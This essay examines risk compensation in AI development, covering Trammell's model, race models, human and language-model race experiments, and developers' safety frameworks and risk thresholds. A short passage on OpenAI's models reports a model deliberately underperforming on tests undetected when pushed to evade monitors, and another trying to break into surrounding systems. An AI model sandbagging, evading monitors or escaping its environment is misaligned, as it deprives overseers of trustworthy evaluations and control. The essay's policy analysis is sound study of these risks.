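A developer could run the same level of risk for years without aiming for it or even thinking about it. In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell (2024) used a small model of a company that wants the best expected outcome to show how this could happen. In one special case, the company's best choice always carries the same probability of catastrophe, however good its safeguards are. In some other cases, better safeguards make catastrophe less likely, and in others they make it more likely.

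### One developer weighing risk against benefit

In Trammell's model, S is the amount of safety work that people have done, and C is how capable the developer's system is and how widely the developer deploys it. Once deployed, the system either causes an existential catastrophe straight away or turns out to be safe. The probability that it is safe, which Trammell calls survival, is

*P = exp(−C/S)*

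where exp(x) means the number 2.718 raised to the power x. Survival is certain when C is zero, and it falls as C rises, but more slowly if there has been more safety work. Only the ratio of C to S matters, so doubling both leaves survival unchanged.

The developer values a catastrophe at zero and a safe system of capability C at C + k. Trammell measures capability by what it is worth to the developer, so each extra unit of C adds one unit of value. The constant k is how much more the developer values having no system than a catastrophe. It is positive for a developer that would rather have no AI than be wiped out by it, and zero for one that thinks the two are equally bad.

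The developer chooses C to make its expected value as large as possible:

*exp(−C/S) × (C + k)*

A little more capability raises the value of success by a proportion 1/(C + k), and lowers the chance of success by a proportion 1/S. The developer should keep adding capability while the first proportion is larger and stop when they are equal, which happens when C + k = S. Its choice, and the survival probability that results, are therefore

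*C = S − k* and *P = exp(−(1 − k/S))*

If k is positive and S is at or below k, no amount of capability is worth the danger, so the developer sets C to zero and survival is certain.

When k is zero, S drops out of the second formula, so survival is exp(−1), or about 0.37, regardless of the amount of safety work. The table shows the effect of raising S from 10 to 20 in this case and three others.

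| Case | Capability chosen | Survival | Survival if capability had not changed | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 10 → 20 | 0.37 → 0.37 | 0.61 | 1 |
| k = 5 | 5 → 15 | 0.61 → 0.47 | 0.78 | 1.8 |
| k = −5 | 15 → 25 | 0.22 → 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| k = 0, and C cannot exceed 10 | 10 → 10 | 0.37 → 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 |

The model's result is the direction in which the probability of survival moves, and the levels are only illustrative. They come from a formula Trammell picked because it was easy to work with, so they don't imply that real developers run a 63% risk of catastrophe. In a reply to a reader, he gave another formula, P = 1 − C²/S, with which survival stays at two thirds when k is zero.

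The case with k = 5 is the most surprising, and Trammell thinks a positive k is typical. With S at 5 or less, this developer builds nothing dangerous and everybody is safe. Better safeguards then make it worthwhile to start building, and survival falls. Trammell compares this with flying. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, so there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

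As S grows, k matters less, and survival approaches 0.37 from above or below. With k = 5, for example, raising S from 50 to 100 lowers survival only from 0.41 to 0.39. An outsider with rough measurements could easily mistake this for homeostasis.

The model also works in reverse. If a developer with k = 0 discovers that S is 10 rather than 20, it halves its capability and survival returns to 0.37. So risk could return to its old level whether S rises or falls, even if the developer has no fixed target. Detecting a fixed target would require a case in which a safety gain let the developer do more, but it had little to gain from doing so. A developer that weighs risk against benefit would then keep most of the safety gain, while one with a fixed target would still do more until risk returned to its old level.

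### Safety work as a price cut

Trammell explains the result with the example of a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes. If carrots become cheaper, she will probably buy more of them, but how many potatoes she buys depends on her tastes. If she likes a certain ratio of the two in her stew, she will use some of the savings to buy more potatoes. If either will do, she will switch to carrots and buy fewer potatoes. If she always spends the same share of her budget on each, she will buy exactly as many potatoes as before.

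For the developer, capability corresponds to the carrots and survival to the potatoes. Better safeguards that double S let it have twice as much capability at the same probability of survival, just as halving the price of carrots lets a shopper buy twice as many for the same money. A developer with k = 0 is like the shopper with fixed budget shares, who buys the same amount of potatoes as before, so its probability of survival stays the same. If k is positive, survival has some value even without the system, which makes capability and survival closer substitutes. The developer then responds to better safeguards by accepting a lower probability of survival.

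In this model, you would fund safety work if you wanted more capability. This depends on the safeguard helping more at higher levels of capability, as it does in Trammell's formula over the relevant range. If a safeguard only made modest systems safer, the developer would give up less capability for the same gain in the chance of survival, and so would have less reason to go further.

The formula also has to make extra capability dangerous enough. Trammell mentions P = S/(C + S) as another formula for which his results hold, but with k = 0, a developer facing it would gain from every extra unit of capability, so it would never settle at a constant risk. Exactly constant risk therefore requires both a suitable formula and a developer with the right preferences, and there is no particular reason to expect either.

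The order of events matters too. Trammell assumes that people outside the company do the safety work first and the developer then chooses C. If the developer chose first and could not change its mind, outside safety work would have its full effect. Reality is somewhere in between, because a developer takes time to build the more capable system that a new safeguard makes acceptable, and risk is lower in the meantime. Trammell also leaves out the possibility that a developer does less safety work of its own when others do more, which would cancel more of the gain.

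### When extra capability is worth little

The last row of the table is the most encouraging. Trammell thinks it is unrealistic that the value of capability grows without limit, because larger systems cost more to build and run. At any given time, even a developer with no worries about safety would stop somewhere. Once a developer reaches that point, better safeguards don't lead it to go further, so all of the safety gain remains.

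If k is 5 and C cannot exceed 10, more safety work first lowers the probability of survival and then raises it. The probability is 1 at S = 5, falls to 0.61 at S = 10 and reaches its lowest point, 0.51, at S = 15, where C reaches 10. It then rises to 0.61 at S = 20 and 0.78 at S = 40. Trammell sees the same pattern in aviation. Early safety improvements made flying safe enough to become popular, which led to crashes that would not otherwise have happened, but later improvements greatly reduced crashes per flight. Airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly, except slightly cheaper tickets and a few minutes saved.

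Trammell points out that the sudden switch at the limit, from using up the whole gain to using up none of it, results from the model's simplicity. Compensation would more plausibly weaken gradually as the developer approached the limit. Its strength depends on how much safety concerns are holding the developer back from what it would otherwise do. Trammell illustrates this with heroin, which he assumes is more enjoyable than alcohol and much less popular only because it is so dangerous. If somebody made heroin as safe as alcohol, it might become more popular than alcohol is now and kill more people than heroin does now.

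The same idea could explain why researchers have found especially strong compensation in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. Going slightly faster often makes a racing driver much more likely to win, while it only gets an ordinary driver to their destination a little earlier. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits the evidence from the roads, where drivers have usually kept most of the benefit of safety measures.

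### Misjudged safeguards

So far we have assumed that the developer knows exactly how well its safeguards work. Suppose instead that it always believes people have done twice as much safety work as they have. It then chooses C = 2S − k. With k = 0, risk is still constant, but much higher than the developer thinks. Actual survival is 0.14 at every level of S, while the developer believes it is 0.37.

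A mistake about the size of an improvement, by contrast, can determine whether survival rises or falls. Suppose a developer with k = 0 judges its risk correctly at S = 10. When S doubles, each unit of capability adds half as much risk as before. If the developer thinks it adds only a third as much, it triples C, and survival falls from 0.37 to 0.22. If the developer thinks it adds two thirds as much, it raises C by only half, and survival rises to 0.47. Safeguards therefore keep more of their benefit when they work better than the developer believes.

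Much of the disagreement over AI risk may be about facts rather than values. One reader of Trammell's post doubted that anyone could tell a capabilities researcher from a safety researcher by how much they valued safety and capability, and thought they mainly disagreed about how large the danger was. Trammell expected their values to differ more than that, but agreed that differences in belief could be the bigger cause of the disagreement. Either way, his main result still holds if the developer misjudges all risks by the same proportion.

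### Are developers holding back at all?

Another reader made the more basic objection that developers can compensate for safety work only if safety concerns are currently holding them back a lot. This reader didn't think they were. The world might go "full steam ahead" until AI either succeeds or causes a disaster, and safety work would then keep its full benefit.

The same reader accepted that developers might hold back in future, and that earlier safety work might then make them less cautious. But the greatest danger would then come from the developer that most underestimated the risk, because it would press ahead while the others waited. Much technical safety research helps people agree on how large the risks are, so it could be valuable just when compensation was strongest.

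Trammell largely accepted that the objection held in 2024. He thought safety concerns were not limiting developers much, because even the most advanced systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous. But he saw a good chance that this would change. If developers could build systems that offered enormous benefits along with a large risk of catastrophe, they would probably stop far short of what they would build without that risk, and better safeguards would then lead them to go further.

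His description of AI systems is now out of date. OpenAI's paused training run shows that developers sometimes hold back, but it doesn't show how much capability they give up. The exchange still leads to a prediction, absent from the other accounts, that developers should compensate more as their systems become more dangerous.

### Harm to others and the dangerous valley

Trammell's model needs only one company, which itself cares about the probability of survival. If most of the harm would fall on outsiders, better safeguards can lead to a problem that Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh call the "dangerous valley" in *Safeguarding the safeguards* (2023). A system is in the valley when it is safe enough for the developer to want to deploy it but not safe enough for deployment to benefit society.

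In an example with invented numbers, a developer will release a system if the risk of disaster is below 5%, while the public would accept only 0.5%. At first the risk is 10%, so the developer keeps the system in the laboratory and the public faces no risk. New safeguards then reduce the risk to 2%, so the developer releases the system and the public faces a 2% risk. If the safeguards had reduced the risk to 0.3%, both the developer and the public would have accepted the release.

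The developer in this example has a fixed limit on the risk it will accept, not a level it aims for. A safety improvement can therefore increase the risk to the public even if the developer's standards stay the same. Guest and colleagues want governments to bring the accepted risk into line with society's interests, for example with licences that let a regulator block a deployment. They still consider work on making AI systems behave as intended extremely valuable, and expect that governments and others can deal with this problem.

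### What rivals add

Competition gives developers another reason to accept risk. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of this in 2016, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. In the model, several firms race to build a transformative AI system, and each can improve its chance of winning by giving up some safety. If the winner's system causes a disaster, every firm gets nothing.

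Firms in this model still cut safety, because a careful firm is more likely to lose to a less careful one, and each firm's cuts encourage the others to cut too. How much they cut depends partly on how much they mind losing. If a firm were just as happy for a rival to win, it would have no reason to cut safety.

*Both eyes open* (2023) builds on a later race model by The Anh Han and colleagues, in which firms either develop safely or skip safety measures and move faster. Some combinations of risk and speed advantage fall in a "dilemma zone", where society would prefer firms to develop safely but they choose to skip safety measures.

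These models explain why racing firms take too much risk. In a 2022 working paper, Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe set out the safety-performance tradeoff model, which describes what happens when safety technology then improves. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* introduces the model with a puzzle. In the puzzle, researchers discover a cheap way to make many AI systems behave as people want, and they tell every company and government about it. Several years later, the systems that companies deploy are just as risky as before.

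Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, explains how this could happen. Each level of safety limits the performance a firm can achieve. A discovery that makes systems safer at any given performance also lets firms reach higher performance at the same risk. Because the firm with the better system tends to beat its rivals, all of them push performance up, which can cancel the whole safety benefit.

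As in Trammell's model, compensation stops when firms reach a point where more performance is too expensive. In an example from the app, small safety improvements don't increase overall safety, which starts to rise only once safety is cheap enough for firms to reach this point. Oddly, safety discoveries may help most when firms care least about safety, because careless firms are already at that point. The model doesn't account for discoveries that move the point, which would allow some compensation even for firms already at it.

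Modeling Cooperation is less worried than Trammell that safety improvements could increase total risk. In the tradeoff model, this happens only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. The group thinks this combination is highly unlikely in practice.

Other work in the same group of papers is about what would make a race safer. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled firms that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance improves a firm's chance of winning but can make the system harder to keep safe. In the main version, any firm can cause a disaster, and all of them are harmed by it. They solved the model by computer because there is no simple formula for the answer.

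When the firms are identical, cheaper computing power can make the race either safer or more dangerous. If safety and performance benefit equally from extra computing power, making it cheaper raises the chance of disaster when a 1% increase in performance reduces safety by more than 1%, and lowers it when the reduction is smaller. A large enough subsidy to one firm can make the chance of disaster arbitrarily small, because the firm gets far enough ahead to be careful. But a smaller subsidy may do harm, and helping a firm that is only somewhat more worried about safety than its rivals often makes the outcome worse.

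Information about rivals can raise or lower risk. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, firms that know more about each other's abilities take more risk. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, a 2022 paper by Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Trager found that making capabilities public usually reduces risk, except in a fiercely competitive race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. Whether openness makes a race safer therefore depends on how the race works, and these models can't establish that for real developers.

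### How much of a safety gain a race gives back

None of these results gives a typical offset share for competing developers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) comes closer. It models three labs during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of all three, but arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize.

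Delay is useful because the labs keep learning about safety, so they reach each level of capability better prepared. But each of the three labs counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, and a head start improves its odds against the others. In Gan's main example, a racing lab will wait another month only if that lowers the total hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule that served the labs' joint interests, the threshold would be 0.25 percentage points. The racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% probability of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and 6% under the common rule.

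Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose other numbers to fit it, so his figures are not estimates of actual risk. His results on changes in safety are more useful here. He varied how much the labs learn from each month of safety research and recalculated how fast they would race.

| Safety learned per month, relative to the main example | Risk if the labs' speed did not change | Computing power spent on capability | Risk after the labs respond | Offset share |
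|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 85.7% | 95% | 89.1% | −0.3 |
| 1 | 75.0% | 50% | 75.0% | none to measure |
| 1.25 | 63.0% | 61% | 66.1% | 0.26 |
| 1.5 | 51.1% | 78% | 59.1% | 0.34 |
| 2 | 31.6% | 95% | 44.0% | 0.29 |

When safety research becomes more productive, the labs speed up, but this offsets only about a quarter to a third of the gain. The compensation is partial even though the labs are competing fiercely. In the last row, they have also reached the limit on capability spending, which is 95% because 5% is reserved for safety.

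The first row is further from homeostasis. When safety research becomes less productive, the labs speed up instead of slowing down to restore the old level of risk, which makes the loss about a third worse. They now learn less about safety from each month of waiting, so they have less reason to wait. If real developers reason like this, bad news about safeguards could make them less cautious, whereas developers with a fixed risk target would become more cautious.

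Forcing the labs to do more safety work has a similar effect to making that work more productive. When Gan raised the share of computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the labs raised the share they used for capability from 50% to 75%, leaving less for customers. The risk still fell, from 75% to 54%.

A lab that slows down on its own reduces risk much less than a common rule does. If one of the three cuts its capability research almost to zero, the others reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and risk falls to 57%. Risk also rises with the number of labs, from 53% with two to 81% with four in the main version. However, the labs in Gan's model choose one speed and keep to it, so they can't react to a rival's latest release as real developers can.

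The answer depends partly on how dangerous the technology is to begin with. Gan describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which two firms race forever if the risk is low but cannot keep racing if it is high. A safety improvement could therefore restart a race that danger had stopped, and the firms would lose their restraint suddenly rather than in proportion to the improvement.

### People playing the race

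The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, also describes the concern behind these models, that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. Evidence on how people behave in such a race is scarce. Experiments on contests have found that people often take more risk when it could improve their position relative to others, or when the winner takes most of the prize, but few of these experiments involved a race to develop a technology.

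*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment that paired people recruited online as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was further ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, and tied players shared it.

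Unsafe choices also increased the winner's chance of a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. This chance was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. Losers kept their smaller earnings.

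The main analysis covered 338 people and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. People chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. The comparison with the 10% group is weaker evidence because they added that group later, and the groups also differed in their members' nationalities.

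These figures can be used to test for a fixed target, although the experiment wasn't designed for that. Multiplying each maximum by the share of Unsafe choices gives an average accumulated risk of about 51% in the 90% group and 33% in the 60% group. If people had been aiming for a 51% risk, those in the 60% group would have needed to choose Unsafe about 85% of the time. They could have done so, and would have gained speed and money, but they chose it 56% of the time. The offset share between these two groups is therefore about zero. The 10% group is less informative because its members couldn't have reached a 51% risk.

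People also didn't seem to weigh the risk very carefully. In the 90% group, two players who always chose Safe could expect to earn 59 points each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect fewer than 7. But a player whose rival always chose Unsafe would do slightly better by doing the same than by staying Safe, so expecting the other player to race was a reason to race, even at the highest risk.

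Players' choices followed their rivals' choices more closely than they followed the level of risk. The odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high when the other player had just done so. A separate test of people's willingness to gamble didn't predict their choices. The title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe development has weaker support. After both players had chosen Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for each player's first choice. Among players whose own last choice was Unsafe, those who were further behind were slightly less likely to choose it again.

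The researchers did not plan these analyses beforehand, and they warn that a link between one player's move and the next doesn't prove that the first caused the second. Still, the result fits the account in which developers accept more risk when a rival does, which some companies' policies already allow.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had seven language models play the same race, and also tested versions with three to five players. Adding competitors didn't consistently make the models choose Unsafe more often, and the effect varied by model. Some models could recall the rules but lost track of the game's state or miscalculated their expected earnings, so their choices are poor evidence of how a company would respond to more rivals.

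Real developers also have far more at stake than £2, and they decide through boards and committees over months. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the winner, whereas in the race models by Gan and by Armstrong and his co-authors, one firm's disaster ruins everyone, so even a losing firm has a reason to want the race to slow down. The players had no such reason, so they may have raced harder than people would if a rival's disaster could ruin them too.

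## What level of risk have the developers said they accept?

None of the seven developers considered here has published a probability of catastrophe that it is willing to accept. Most of the limits in their frameworks describe what a model can do or which safeguards it needs, and people inside the company judge whether the remaining risk is low enough. Regulators of aviation and nuclear power, where accidents are also rare and terrible, have put numbers on acceptable risk.

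### Numbers in aviation and nuclear power

American and European regulators require the makers of large airliners to show that each fault that would destroy the aircraft is "extremely improbable", which they take to mean about one in a billion per hour of flight. They based this figure on past accidents. Airliners had been having roughly one serious accident per million flying hours, and about a tenth of these came from faults in the aircraft's systems, so the regulators allowed one in ten million per hour for all such faults together. They then assumed that an aircraft might have a hundred possible faults that would destroy it, and divided the allowance equally among them.

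Aviation doctors use a similar calculation for pilots. Under the "1% rule", an airline pilot with a medical condition may keep flying if the chance that it will suddenly incapacitate them is no more than 1% a year, which is about one in a million per hour. Only around a tenth of a flight, mainly take-off and landing, is so critical that a collapse could cause a crash. The calculation also assumes that the other pilot would fail to take over about once in a hundred times. The risk of a crash per flying hour is therefore about

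*1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000*

which matches the limit for a fault in the aircraft. The rule accepts a fairly high risk of illness because there is a second pilot, and the calculation doesn't work for somebody who flies alone. In effect, a safeguard lets less healthy people fly while the risk to passengers stays within the limit.

British nuclear regulators treat a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as the highest risk a site may impose on any member of the public, and 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, operators must keep reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets relative safety goals, under which reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face.

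All these numbers are upper limits, but operators can sometimes let risk rise toward them. If an American plant's estimated chance of damage to the reactor core is below 1 in 10,000 a year, the Commission will consider changes that raise it by up to 1 in 100,000, such as longer repairs while the reactor is running. A plant that has become much safer can therefore give up a little of that safety for convenience. British operators have a duty to keep reducing risk, which makes this harder.

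### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in July 2026, has four capability thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower of these two if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team with none of the world's few hundred leading specialists could use it to develop a new weapon capable of at least as much damage as COVID-19.

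Another threshold covers AI systems that people rely on so heavily, and give so much access, that the systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The last covers automated research, and Anthropic considers it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI systems doing AI research have plausibly doubled the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, if the effective resources behind its models normally grow ninefold a year, doubling the pace means two years' growth in one, or 81-fold.

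For each threshold, Anthropic sets out its own plans next to its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations come close to setting a limit on risk. At the lower weapons threshold, for example, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using or stealing the model. But Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations if its rivals don't.

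Anthropic's own plan at that threshold is a minimum standard for safeguards. It will keep filters at least as robust as its first set, along with access controls and rewards for people who report ways around them, and it expects this to satisfy the industry recommendation too. But this standard doesn't limit risk by itself, because if models became more dangerous while the filters stayed equally robust, the risk would rise even though Anthropic was keeping to its plan.

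Plans differ most from recommendations at the threshold for automated research. Anthropic recommends that a developer at that threshold be able to show that even malicious insiders, including the chief executive, could not get significant help from the model in causing a catastrophe. Its own plan includes ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its AI development, and systematic tests of how its models behave. Anthropic writes that, for AI this advanced, it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level".

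Anthropic's official policy is to decide case by case whether to go ahead, by weighing risks against benefits. In each Risk Report, the company must assess the risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, assess the overall risk, and explain whether the benefits justify the overall risk. Anthropic describes these reports as quantifying risk across its deployed models, but the policy sets no numerical limit. The policy replaced a promise to keep the company's own risk at an acceptable level regardless of what its rivals did.

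Anthropic's approval rules are stricter when it relies on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger that rivals' models already pose. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve a Risk Report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint board members. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must also explicitly approve it. If Anthropic considers the industry's total risk high and relies even partly on this argument, it must describe how its safeguards compare with its rivals', the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. These rules make a marginal-risk decision more visible and harder to approve, but they do not limit how much risk the company can accept.

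One passage contains a fixed point of comparison. Under it, once Anthropic has described its safeguards in a Risk Report, it should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes to them do not significantly raise the level of risk. The company could therefore relax one safeguard if it strengthened another and still comply, which would be risk compensation on a small scale. However, the passage concerns changes in safeguards, and the most important source of new risk is usually a more capable model.

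### OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability under the framework: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model generally reaches the "High" level if it makes existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and the "Critical" level if it opens a new kind of route. For biology, a High model can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, while a Critical one can, for example, help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

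To decide whether a model has High biological capability, OpenAI compares the help the model gives a novice with the help available from 2021 tools. This fixed baseline prevents one kind of gradual loosening of the standard. If OpenAI instead compared each new model with last year's AI, each might seem to add only a little, and none might ever cross the threshold.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical also needs them during development. The framework also requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until the company has specified what safeguards at that level must achieve.

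OpenAI limits risk itself by requiring safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the chance of severe harm. Its staff first list the plausible ways a malicious user or the model itself could cause harm. They choose safeguards for each, and decide how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what threshold to set for it. They then report on the safeguards and the remaining risk to the Safety Advisory Group, which also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests or propose stronger safeguards.

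OpenAI may therefore have numbers for individual safeguards, but it has not published a rule for combining them into a total risk or a limit on that total. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains that the framework doesn't specify a level of assurance and so "isn't much of a commitment". I think that is a fair criticism of the outcome, though somewhat harsh on the process, since OpenAI did commit to specific reports and reviews.

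In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and that the model's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk for release. The phrase "sufficiently minimised" leaves a lot of room for judgement. In tests of attempts to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In another test, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

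But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. OpenAI may well have been right that the improvements were enough, but an outsider can't tell whether a better refusal rate combined with worse monitoring raised or lowered the total risk. A numerical limit would have required the company to attempt to estimate that total.

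OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers the company's legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The newer document covers much smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable" levels unless further safeguards sufficiently reduce it. It allows a safety margin, and treats a model as having crossed a threshold if it can't rule this out. It also records why it considers the risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail.

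OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model. Its methods for estimating the risk of harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, are still at an early stage. OpenAI could therefore compare its estimates for most of these dangers with a numerical limit, but it doesn't publish one.

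OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced changes to the company's Preparedness Framework, including safeguards that cover training as well as deployment. The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI regards this as an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity. Safety cases could put more pressure on the company to state what level of risk it accepts, since it is hard to argue that a system is safe enough without deciding what counts as safe enough.

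### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

The other five developers published frameworks in 2025 that also express acceptable risk mostly in words. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version lists "critical capability levels" and provides for a pre-release review of the argument that safeguards have made the risk manageable. Under its framework, Amazon can't release a model that reaches a critical capability unless appropriate safeguards are in place. Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it couldn't sufficiently mitigate.

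Meta's 2025 framework starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to the abilities that would cause them. If a model would "uniquely enable" such an outcome, Meta stops developing it. If the model would give significant help without fully enabling it, Meta keeps the model inside the company until safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate". The limit for stopping development is partly relative, because a model doesn't "uniquely" enable an outcome if a rival's model can do the same.

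Only xAI set numerical conditions for release. Under its August 2025 framework, a model could be released only if it answered "less than 1 out of 20" restricted queries, such as those about biological weapons, and was dishonest "less than 1 out of 2" times on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure.

Outsiders can check these figures, unlike the word "acceptable", but the figures measure behaviour on a test, not the chance of harm. If each attempt to get a forbidden answer had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 14 times would have a 51% chance of getting at least one. The harm from that answer would depend on how much information the model could provide, so the danger could grow while the score stayed the same.

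| Framework | Limit on the developer's own risk | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No fixed limit; the company weighs risk against benefit | None for acceptable risk |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Ceiling in words: risk "sufficiently minimized" | Size of harm, but no probability |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Ceiling in words: "acceptable" residual risk, with a safety margin | Size of harm, but no probability |
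| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Ceiling in words, after a review of safeguards | None for acceptable risk |
| Meta, 2025 | Ceiling in words: "moderate" risk | None for acceptable risk |
| xAI, August 2025 | Ceilings on test results | 1 in 20 restricted queries answered; 1 in 2 dishonest answers |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Ceiling in words: risk sufficiently mitigated | None for acceptable risk |
| Amazon, 2025 | Safeguards required above a capability threshold | None for acceptable risk |

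### When a rival accepts more risk

OpenAI and Anthropic both let what their rivals do affect what they require of themselves, though in different ways. A developer with a fixed target for its own risk would not change that target because a rival had released something dangerous.

Under the April 2025 update to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must also judge that lowering them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) repeats these conditions. Fortune described the policy more broadly, reporting that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already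 released a similar one.

An example with invented numbers shows what the clause allows. A rival's unprotected model creates a 1% yearly risk of a disastrous cyberattack, and OpenAI's well-protected model adds 0.1 percentage points. OpenAI then relaxes its filters, and some attackers switch from the rival's model to OpenAI's. The risk from OpenAI's model rises to 0.5%, but the risk from the rival's model falls, so the total rises only from 1.1% to 1.15%. OpenAI could reasonably call that increase small, even though its own model had become five times as dangerous. A developer with a target for the total risk in the world would instead become more careful when a rival became reckless.

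An appendix to Anthropic's policy sets out its commitments on competitors, which mostly concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument, it will reduce overall risk at least as much as they do, again delaying if necessary. If a competitor has only found a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay development or deployment.

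These commitments can raise Anthropic's standards as well as lower them, since Anthropic must be careful when its rivals are. But none of them requires a delay in the hardest case, when a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic would then weigh risks against benefits, with the extra approvals if it relied on marginal risk. It says it would strongly consider pausing in situations the commitments don't cover, and concedes that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

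### Should developers state a number?

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compared capability thresholds with risk thresholds in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold might, for example, limit how many percentage points a model could add to the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage. They consider risk thresholds more principled because people ultimately care about harm, and a capability matters only for the harm it might lead to. Expressing acceptable risk as a number also lets a company treat different dangers consistently and lets the public object if the number is too high.

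The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate the risk reliably. A company under commercial pressure can also adjust its estimate more easily than its model. The public would bear most of the harm, so it is questionable whether a company should choose the threshold at all. Koessler and her co-authors recommend that developers define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They think regulators should ultimately set the risk thresholds, and that these should play a more direct part in decisions if risk estimates improve.

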